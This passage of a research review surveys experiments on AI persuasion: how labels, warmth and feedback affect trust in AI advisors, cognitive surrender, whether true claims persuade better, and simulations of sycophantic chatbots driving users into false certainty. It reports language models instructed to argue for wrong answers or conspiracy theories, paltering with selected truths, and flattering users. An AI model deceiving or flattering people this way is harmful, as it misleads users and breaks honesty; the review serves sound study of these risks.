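Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments didn't know for certain what they were talking to, so the AI's lead did not depend on a label. A label can still change how people behave. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments Tomaino ran with S. Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against whatever the participant had first said.

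People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and changed their minds more. In Tomaino's explanation, arguing makes people harder to persuade because they think of reasons for what they already believe. People enjoy changing someone else's mind, but they expect an AI's position to be fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it.

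Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer. Tomaino gives no effect sizes in his account, so it is hard to say how much any of this matters in practice.

The belief that an AI won't change its answer is sometimes right. MIT Sloan reports that when consultants challenged a language model's suggestions, it argued more strongly for its original answer. But a sycophantic chatbot changes its answer too easily when a user disagrees.

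Other research agrees with parts of this account. As Tomaino's account would suggest for written messages, which readers cannot answer, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that the labels did not make messages less persuasive. Reason, an American magazine, describes a debate experiment with GPT-4 in which people who believed that their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. The experiment did not assign those beliefs, however, and people may have guessed that their opponent was a machine because it argued well.

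Results on conspiracy theories fit less well. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, presenting the exchange as a debate did not substantially weaken the effect, although a debate ought to encourage people to argue back. Perhaps counterargument protects people best on questions of taste, where anyone can think of a reason for preferring the evening. Believers in a conspiracy theory may run out of reasons once the AI has answered the ones they gave.

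People can also dismiss an AI that disagrees with them. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, from the University of Michigan, describes an experiment in which 482 Americans chose what to do in a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then read one reply from an AI. Agreement made them more confident in their choice. Disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence, but it made the AI seem more machine-like and less able to understand emotions.

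AI systems could also reduce counterargument by leaving people less time for it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, instant replies may have given participants less chance to evaluate each claim. If so, the AI's influence should have faded faster than the human persuaders', because views that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. The follow-up survey showed no sign of that. The AI systems had kept about 14% of their original effect and the human persuaders about 5%, though both remainders were small and uncertain.

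### Tailoring and warmth

Tailoring an argument to someone's background is different from answering their reasons, and the evidence that tailoring persuades is mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reviews several studies. In debates, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it knew personal details about the other person. Among voters, a retrospective analysis of conversations identified personalisation as the best strategy, but it made no significant difference when the researchers added a comparison group without personalisation. The 2025 project with almost 77,000 people also found little benefit.

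Yazan and colleagues tested tailoring and warmth together, on a question about which people had no prior opinion. They told 407 British participants about a fictional city that planned to build an automatic flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, always using the same list of points. Afterwards, participants answered both questions again.

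The assistant had four versions. The plain one gave a short answer and three bullet points. The warm one also praised the question and added emojis. The tailored one explained the same points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The fourth was both warm and tailored.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made it about 7 points less persuasive. Adding both made it 3.6 points less persuasive, which was not a significant difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have made the intention to persuade more obvious, or that analogies about someone's hobby diluted the arguments.

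It is safer to conclude that neither warmth nor tailoring helped than that they backfired. With this sample, the researchers could reliably detect a standardised effect of 0.20 for either cue and 0.24 for the combination. The effects they found were smaller, about 0.15 and 0.20 respectively, and significant results near the limit of what a study can detect are often exaggerated. When the researchers allowed for the length and readability of the replies, warmth alone and tailoring alone no longer had significant effects.

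Decisions hardly depended on the version of the assistant. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget, depending on the version, rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so some people might have switched simply because the researchers asked twice. But because the switching was so lopsided, the arguments probably account for much of it. The plain assistant, which didn't flatter people or know anything about them, was enough to overturn most people's agreement with a panel of experts on a subject unfamiliar to them.

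### Whether feeling heard changes beliefs

AI systems are good at making people feel heard. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people read replies meant to support someone who had suffered verbal harassment. They felt more heard after replies from a language model (average rating 5.43) than after replies from human experts (4.15) or non-experts (4.39). They also felt better able to cope.

Persuasive conversations often get higher ratings for warmth and understanding, but this does not show that people believe chatbots because they feel heard. People who have just changed their minds may look back on the conversation more favourably, and a detailed answer to someone's worry both gives them information and makes them feel understood. To test whether feeling heard persuades people, researchers need to vary how well a conversation partner listens while keeping what the partner says the same.

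Erik Santoro, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Roni Porat published *Listen for a change?*, a preregistered field experiment, in 2025. Trained professional canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers decided at random whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant, and separately whether the canvasser practised attentive, nonjudgmental listening. They measured people's attitudes immediately afterwards and again five weeks later.

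A large experiment on a contentious subject tested whether canvassers who told people a story were more persuasive when they also listened well. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the change lasted, but good listening added nothing to the effect. The canvassers evidently did listen better, since people had a better opinion of them and thought more about the conversation. Feeling heard may still matter in other circumstances, and some psychologists have reported that good listening during a disagreement makes people's views less extreme.

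Several results suggest that persuasion does not depend mainly on feeling understood. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found that readers rated advice labelled as AI-generated lower for emotional empathy than advice labelled as human (3.08 against 3.41). If feeling understood drove persuasion, an AI label should therefore make a conversation less persuasive, but Tomaino found the opposite. Costello and colleagues linked larger drops in conspiracy belief to factual argument rather than to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy, although these are correlations and a language model did the classifying. Among Hackenburg and colleagues' human persuaders, those who relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

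Most of the evidence therefore suggests that what a source tells people matters more than how well it seems to understand them. The content need not be facts, since Santoro and his co-authors changed attitudes with a single story. We can't yet say exactly how much of the effect comes from information and how much from rapport, because slowing the AI down changed both. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower for making them feel understood. Costello and colleagues removed the information but kept the conversation, but none of these experiments separately varied how many facts an AI gave and how well it listened.

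Rapport could still matter by keeping people in the conversation. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-4 in which human persuaders were better at asking questions, but the AI wrote four times as many sentences and people found talking to it more pleasant. Researchers pay participants to stay for at least a few turns. Outside an experiment, people can leave as soon as they are bored or annoyed, so a source has to hold their attention before it can give them dozens of claims.

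## Whether people can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one

Deferring to Tom does Mira little harm if she notices when he stops being reliable. Psychologists disagree about how well people notice this.

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five colleagues argued that people must be fairly good at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. If speakers regularly misled them, listeners would be worse off for listening and would eventually stop. They haven't stopped, so they probably have some way of filtering what they hear. Sperber and his colleagues called these abilities epistemic vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, and they judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning.

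Even young children can sometimes tell a reliable source from an unreliable one. In 2005 Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris had preschool children watch one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. Four-year-olds then preferred to learn new words from the accurate adult. For adults, Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments supports him. It found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. But people who ignored every message, true or false, would produce the same result, so a failed campaign is weak evidence of good judgement.

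In the early 1990s, Daniel Gilbert argued that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it, and need a further, effortful step to reject it. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had people read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red, and then recommend a prison sentence. Some readers had to search for digits on the screen at the same time. These distracted readers recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime look worse, and about 6 when they made it look milder. For readers without the extra task, the gap was about one year.

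The participants in that experiment could not have known anything about the crimes. In 2009 Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann reported that distraction did not make people accept statements that conflicted with what they knew well. Both results can be right if people easily reject falsehoods about familiar subjects but tend to believe them about unfamiliar ones.

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. He considers this sensible because most people are honest most of the time. The best-known figure supporting his theory comes from Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, who in 2006 pooled the judgements of more than 24,000 people trying to tell lies from truths. These people were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

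These figures mean that people called 47% of lies and 39% of truths a lie, so when a judge calls a statement a lie, the odds that it is one rise by a factor of 47/39, or 1.2. If one statement in ten is a lie, that raises the chance from 10% to about 12%. With that share of lies, judges would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who believed everything.

Bond and DePaulo's judges mostly watched strangers and could not check any facts. Levine argues that people usually catch lies later, from evidence or from someone else. Mercier accepts that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, but thinks they guard against deception by judging the content of a claim and the speaker's record. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how often people use content and record to judge a source.

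### Advisors that are always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested both kinds of evidence by controlling how often an AI advisor was right. Their 30 two-option questions were deliberately deceptive and covered physics (15), probability (6), facts (5) and logic (4). One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% right, though their average confidence was 64%.

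Each participant answered all 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's own answer, to test what participants had learned about it. The instructions described the advisor only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

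The table shows how often participants ended up on the advisor's side in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Advisor | Feedback | Had been always right | Had been right half the time | Had been always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | GPT-4.5 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | GPT-4.5 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
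| 3 (420 students) | GPT-4.5 | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (263 online adults) | GPT-5 | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, participants relied much less on an advisor that had been wrong. Without it, they made no significant distinction between an advisor that had been right four times and one that had been wrong four times. (In Experiment 3, the 10-point lead of the always-wrong advisor without feedback could easily be chance.)

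Participants' confidence explains why the percentages differ so much between experiments. In Experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about, with confidence averaging 21% and 23% respectively. In Experiment 3, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. In Experiment 4, confidence averaged 90%, and the advisor was right half the time.

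The paper's abstract reports 67% against 21% with feedback and 48% against 38% without, all from Experiment 3. A reader who saw only those figures would underestimate a bad advisor's influence on people who are nearly guessing, which was 89% in Experiment 2. The abstract also reports that people trusted AI advisors more than human ones, by 83% to 65%. Those figures are averages over all five conversations in Experiment 4, including those in which the advisor took the participant's side from the start.

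Experiments 1 to 3 used psychology undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Participants in Experiment 4 had an average age of 37, but they all received feedback, so the finding that people fail without feedback comes entirely from students. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers.

#### What participants could have learned

Suppose a participant starts out thinking that the advisor is equally likely to have any accuracy rate from 0% to 100%. After seeing the advisor get four out of four answers wrong, the participant should expect an accuracy rate of 1/6, or 17%. Because each question had only two answers, the participant should choose the one the advisor argued against. In Experiment 1, 61% still sided with the advisor.

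The participants who followed the always-right advisor in Experiment 3 had a better reason to do so. Feedback had shown them that the advisor was right four times out of four, and that they had been wrong about two answers they felt sure of. The 67% who switched were following a source with a better record than their own. They gave up a correct answer only because the researchers had made the advisor give a wrong one on that question.

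Participants got no feedback, and the experiments also largely prevented them from judging the advisor by whether it agreed with what they knew. Half of each participant's confident answers in the first four conversations were wrong by design. An advisor that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with exactly two of the four answers, so anyone judging by agreement would have rated them the same.

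This helps explain why earlier research found people better at judging sources. In experiments by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger in 2000, people who guessed the dates of historical events learned which advisors were better without feedback. A wildly wrong date is much stronger evidence of an advisor's ignorance than a wrong choice between two answers. Outside the laboratory, people are probably right more than half the time when they feel sure, so a source's disagreement with them is better evidence about the source than it was here.

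Participants could still find clues in the advisor's arguments, since the language models made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer. Participants picked up on some of these clues. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, the model persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Yet those who had resisted its wrong answers trusted it no less on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

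People's opinions of an advisor were often more accurate than their decisions about whether to follow it. In Experiment 2, participants correctly reported that the always-right advisor had made fewer mistakes than the others, but followed all of them equally. In Experiment 1, they rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its advice.

#### Telling mistakes from deceit

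The researchers had told the models to argue for wrong answers. In Experiment 1, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the advisor's wrong statements were errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for a wrong answer. They rated the always-wrong advisor 5.7 for error and 5.9 for instruction. The two ratings were also nearly identical for the other two advisors, so participants who suspected one explanation generally suspected the other as much.

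They had little basis for telling a mistaken advisor from a lying one, because both can write the same sentence. The difference matters for what to do next. An advisor that makes honest mistakes will probably go wrong on difficult subjects. One that deceives may give excellent advice until a wrong answer serves its purpose, as the always-right advisor did in Experiment 3, so its good record doesn't protect people from being misled.

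#### Human advisors

In Experiment 4, the human advisors were other participants, whom the researchers assigned to argue for one answer. They had struggled with the same questions, and in 48% of conversations they had to argue against their own first answer. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as theirs. Because the experiment compared a knowledgeable system with amateurs, it provides little evidence about how people would weigh GPT-5 against a physics teacher.

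A good record helped GPT-5 but had no detectable benefit for the human advisors. One possible reason is that they explained even correct answers badly. When they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". If such claims put participants off, the participants were paying attention to content, as Mercier would expect.

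On the first question, before either kind of advisor had a track record, people who had disagreed with GPT-5 switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the human advisors. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than building up through experience.

### Cognitive surrender

Participants in those experiments had to talk to the advisor, but in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people decide whether to consult one. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles designed to suggest a wrong answer at first glance. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10.

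Some participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and others confidently but wrongly. In the first experiment, people working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*). Once people had opened the chat, they followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even after it had misled them.

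Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for one step of their own reasoning. The data don't quite support the name, because a person who checked the answer and missed the mistake would look the same in the results. But a puzzle like the bat-and-ball problem takes seconds to check, so many of those who followed a wrong answer probably didn't check it.

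Surrendering may still benefit people. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, people would gain from access on average whenever the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time (15/(25 + 15)). Current assistants solve such puzzles far more often than that. Shaw told Dolan that the behaviour can be adaptive, and that the important question is whether people know when the AI is helping them think and when it is thinking for them.

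In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not remove the pattern. In the third, which had 450 participants, half could earn 20 cents for a correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback probably accounted for much of the difference.

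Participants who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, resisted wrong advice more often, as did those who scored higher on fluid intelligence. Participants who trusted AI more resisted wrong advice less often. Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition were harder to persuade, but that people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were not.

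### Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

If arguments for true claims are more persuasive than arguments for false ones, people could form roughly accurate beliefs without working out which sources are reliable. This difference in persuasiveness is called the truth advantage. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it exists, partly because researchers measure it differently.

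Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted about every question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. A later experiment used DeepSeek v3 and some different questions.

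Quiz takers chose the answer Claude wanted 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of truth, because people working alone already got 70% of the questions right. The persuader's effect is how far it moved people from that baseline. The last two columns therefore show how many times larger the odds of choosing the persuader's answer became, calculated from the average accuracy in each group.

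| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when persuader argued for the wrong answer | Increase in odds, right answer | Increase in odds, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 82% | 55% | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Paid humans | 70% | 78% | 62% | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75% | 84% | 58% | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |

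By this measure, Claude and the human persuaders were each as good at arguing for wrong answers as for right ones, while DeepSeek seems to have been better at arguing for wrong ones. The quiz takers' existing knowledge protected them, and most of them avoided most of the wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues also found signs of vigilance. As the quiz went on, people became less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but they followed its right advice about as often as before. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%. Similar experiences with a human persuader made no difference.

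These analyses were exploratory, but they conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that participants failed to learn without feedback. The quiz may have made learning easier. Quiz takers usually knew the right answer, so a persuader who contradicted them was usually wrong, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants were wrong about half of the things they felt sure of.

#### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

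*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The experiments kept only people who rated the theory's truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. This and other exclusions left 2,724 people. GPT-4o was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

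| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change in belief when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | −12.1 | +13.7 |
| Standard | 814 | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | −11.2 | +4.8 |

In the first two experiments, the average shift did not differ significantly between people who heard the case for their theory and people who heard the case against it. But in the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against it moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. Participants also rated the version that argued for the theory as better informed and more collaborative, and it raised their trust in AI more.

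The instruction to use only accurate arguments created a truth advantage. GPT-4o refused or failed to support the theory in about 15% of conversations, sometimes because it began by arguing for the theory and then reversed its position as it presented the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was much smaller than before. But the facts alone still misled people somewhat. A persuader can choose true statements that point to a false conclusion, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations whose claims an AI fact-checker rated most accurate, belief in the theory rose by 8 to 13 points.

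After each conversation in which the AI argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them, and a second AI session corrected the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it started. As in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people adjusted well once someone they had reason to trust told them the truth about the source.

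#### Why the results differ

The strongest explanation for the disagreement is how sure people are at the start. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which an advisor's record could not affect the comparison. Arguing for the truth gave a language model an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% sure of their answer, and about 17 points with people who were 90% sure. Confidence helped people resist persuasion much more when they were right than when they were wrong. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, so we would expect them to find little or no truth advantage, which is what they found.

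Truth offers people limited protection because its advantage over falsehood nearly disappears when they are unsure, which is probably when they most often consult a chatbot. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

Conversation also helps people tell right advice from wrong. In Experiment 3 without feedback, a one-line hint persuaded people 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, so the right answers were not more plausible in themselves. The gap of 81% to 48% appeared only when the advisor had to argue its case. Some wrong answers are hard to defend for long. In one question, people had to say on which day a sourdough starter that doubles daily is half as big as it will be on day 10. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for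 day 5.

A more disciplined persuader is less likely to give up a wrong answer. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together abandoned wrong answers in 8% of conversations and a right answer only once in 1,467, but GPT-5 never abandoned either in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the questions on which the models gave up most often before the GPT-5 conversations, but this explains only part of the change. GPT-5 also made more misleading statements than GPT-4.5 when it argued for a wrong answer. In Experiment 4, people who disagreed with GPT-5 came round to its answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

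The human advisors in the same experiment did have a clear truth advantage, of 65% to 33%. This advantage was largest when they had to argue against what they believed, so they may simply have been poor liars. Liu and colleagues' human persuaders, who could earn money by misleading people, showed little sign of this weakness.

It is also hard to separate the effect of truth from the effect of a language model's own opinion. A model that argues for the true answer is usually arguing for the answer it would have given anyway, and it may do so more fluently. If its training had taught it a falsehood, the falsehood might have that advantage instead. The human advisors provide some evidence that truth itself helps, because they succeeded about as often when arguing for the true answer to questions they had initially got wrong (57%) as to questions they had got right (55%).

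### How often users check AI replies

Participants in laboratory studies know they are being tested, and often can't look anything up. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead analysed real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. It used a language model to sort 489,283 user replies, about 369,000 of which followed a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked.

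Users checked or challenged the assistant in 28.7% of those cases. Biswas and Lin count "Are you sure?" as checking and a correction as challenging. In the other cases, users carried on, which may mean they believed the answer, didn't care or had already looked it up.

The records show what users said next but not which websites they visited, so the true rate of checking could be higher. It could also be lower among people in general, because one collection contains only conversations that users chose to publish, and the other only conversations that users agreed to share with researchers. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the cases that the language model had labelled as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

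The assistants gave users little to check their claims against. They referred to research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of the replies but gave a web address in only 1.3%, although Perplexity and other services may also show sources that don't appear in the saved text. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is therefore usually asking the system that made the claim.

Users did slightly more checking relative to challenging when replies used uncertain wording, such as "this may depend on", which fits the idea that people treat hesitation as a reason to ask more. Scrutiny was concentrated in some conversations, and once Biswas and Lin allowed for differences between conversations, having questioned one reply did little to predict whether a user would question the next. They could not tell whether users questioned wrong answers more than right ones, so the 28.7% rate of scrutiny does not show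 how well users judged reliability.

### Whether people trust algorithms too much or too little

Research on older kinds of software produced two findings that seem to conflict. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion. People in their experiments could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or a human, and those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described algorithm appreciation. When people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph and then received advice, they moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way towards it if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought the same advice came from other people.

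The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people the algorithm's errors and Logg and her colleagues did not. Recent experiments with language models show the same pattern. Jones and colleagues' participants at first trusted GPT-5 much more than a human, but relied on it far less if feedback showed that it was right only half the time. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became warier of Claude after catching it arguing for a wrong answer, but didn't become warier of people.

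People may hold errors against machines because they expect machines to be consistent. A calculator that gets one sum wrong is probably broken, whereas a person who gets one wrong may only have slipped. A single mistake is weaker evidence that a language model is unreliable, because it can fail at an easy question and then answer a hard one correctly. A user who gives up on it after one mistake may lose good advice, and one who sees it answer a few hard questions may trust it too much.

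People who trust an algorithm more than a person do not necessarily trust it too much, since the algorithm may be more reliable. Logg and her colleagues found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and that their forecasts were less accurate as a result. By contrast, Marcoccia and colleagues found that AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know" even when the advice was wrong.

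The mistake people make seems to depend heavily on whether they have seen the system fail. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, participants never learned the right answers, and on the last question those with a very poor advisor followed it as readily as those with a perfect one.

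## What repeated conversations do to belief

Nearly all the experiments described so far took place in a single session. Someone who uses a chatbot for weeks comes back with beliefs that earlier conversations have already changed, and those beliefs affect how they word the next question.

Suppose Mira suspects that her manager is keeping her off the best projects. She asks a chatbot whether this could be true, and it replies that her suspicion is understandable and lists some reasons a manager might do this. A week later, she asks why her manager is holding her back, and the chatbot will tend to explain what it had earlier only called possible. Mira also mentions new details, such as a meeting nobody invited her to, and the chatbot works them into the story. By the third week, she has a coherent account that matches everything she has noticed, but all the chatbot's information about her manager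 came from her.

### The arithmetic of repeated agreement

Suppose Mira starts 50% sure that her idea is true, and assumes the chatbot agrees with true ideas 90% of the time and with false ones 30% of the time. Each agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by 90/30, or 3. After four agreements the odds are 81 to 1, and she is about 99% sure.

If the chatbot in fact agrees with false ideas 80% of the time and true ones 90% of the time, each agreement should multiply the odds that an idea is true by only 90/80, or 1.125. Four agreements would raise even odds to about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%.

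| Agreements in a row | How sure Mira becomes | How sure she should be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 53% |
| 2 | 90% | 56% |
| 4 | 99% | 62% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 76% |

Even the figures in the last column are too high, because they are calculated as if each answer were separate evidence. If the chatbot would have given the same answer each time, she should stay at 53%.

Mira's reasoning is valid, but she is wrong about how often the chatbot agrees with false ideas. It agrees 80% of the time, so a false idea gets four agreements in a row 41% of the time (0.8⁴). She takes four agreements as strong evidence because she assumes a rate of 30%, which would make them happen less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴).

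Occasional disagreement from the chatbot isn't enough to correct her. She believes it disagrees with 10% of true ideas and 70% of false ones, so each disagreement divides her odds by 7, while each agreement triples them. But if her idea is false, she hears about four agreements for every disagreement, so over five answers her odds grow by a factor of about 12 (81/7). As long as she keeps her assumption, she will tend to become surer of a false idea whenever the chatbot agrees with more than about 64% of false ideas.

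### A simulation of users who reason correctly

Mira's calculation leaves out the feedback because it keeps the chatbot's agreement rate the same however sure she is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) includes the feedback in a computer simulation. The simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% chance. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps.

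1. The user states an opinion. The surer she is of a claim, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial reply it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. In a flattering reply it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
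4. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that every reply is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of flattering replies from 0% to 100% and simulated 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

In this model each reply changes the odds by a factor of 1.5 (60/40), so a user becomes 99% confident in a false claim once she has heard 12 more replies for it than for the true one. With an impartial chatbot, this happens by bad luck in fewer than 1% of conversations. It happens significantly more often when only 10% of replies are flattering, and in half of conversations when all of them are. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put the share of flattering replies from leading models at 50% to 70%.

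The assumptions imply a tipping point. If the user is sure of the false claim to degree *x*, and the share of flattering replies is *s*, the chance that the next reply supports the false claim is

*s* × *x* + (1 − *s*) × 0.4

When this is above one half, she becomes surer of the false claim on average, which makes the next reply more likely to support it. Below that point, the impartial replies tend to make her less sure. The table shows how sure she has to be before the replies start to strengthen her false belief. The last column is for a chatbot that flatters only by choosing which true facts to report.

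| Share of flattering replies | Tipping point if the chatbot can invent facts | Tipping point if it reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | none |
| 30% | 73% | none |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

Chandra and colleagues found that restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which fact to share. Sometimes both facts support the truth, and a flattering chatbot that can't lie has nothing to offer in support of the false claim. On most days, though, at least one fact supports the false claim, and the chatbot shares that one without mentioning the other.

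#### Users who know that the chatbot flatters

In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may flatter her but not how often, and she estimates this from how closely its replies follow what she says. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were flattering, they still happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. From 60% upwards, spirals became less common because the user could tell that the chatbot was flattering her and stopped learning anything from its replies.

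A chatbot is most dangerous to a wary user when it is honest often enough to be worth believing. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made matters worse for a wary user. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions, so she finds it harder to notice that the chatbot is choosing facts to please her.

People could resist better than the ideal reasoner that Chandra and colleagues describe as an upper limit. They reason less well, but they have friends and newspapers and can leave the conversation, which the simulated user can't. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model in which strong enough outside evidence can reverse a spiral. The simulation by Chandra and colleagues also starts users at 50% belief, which is high for the claims that real spirals involve. Few people think it equally likely that they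 have or haven't overturned modern physics, and the simulated users who started out leaning towards the truth spiralled less often. The simulation shows that flattery can produce false certainty without any error of reasoning, but not how often it does so.

### Trials that lasted several weeks

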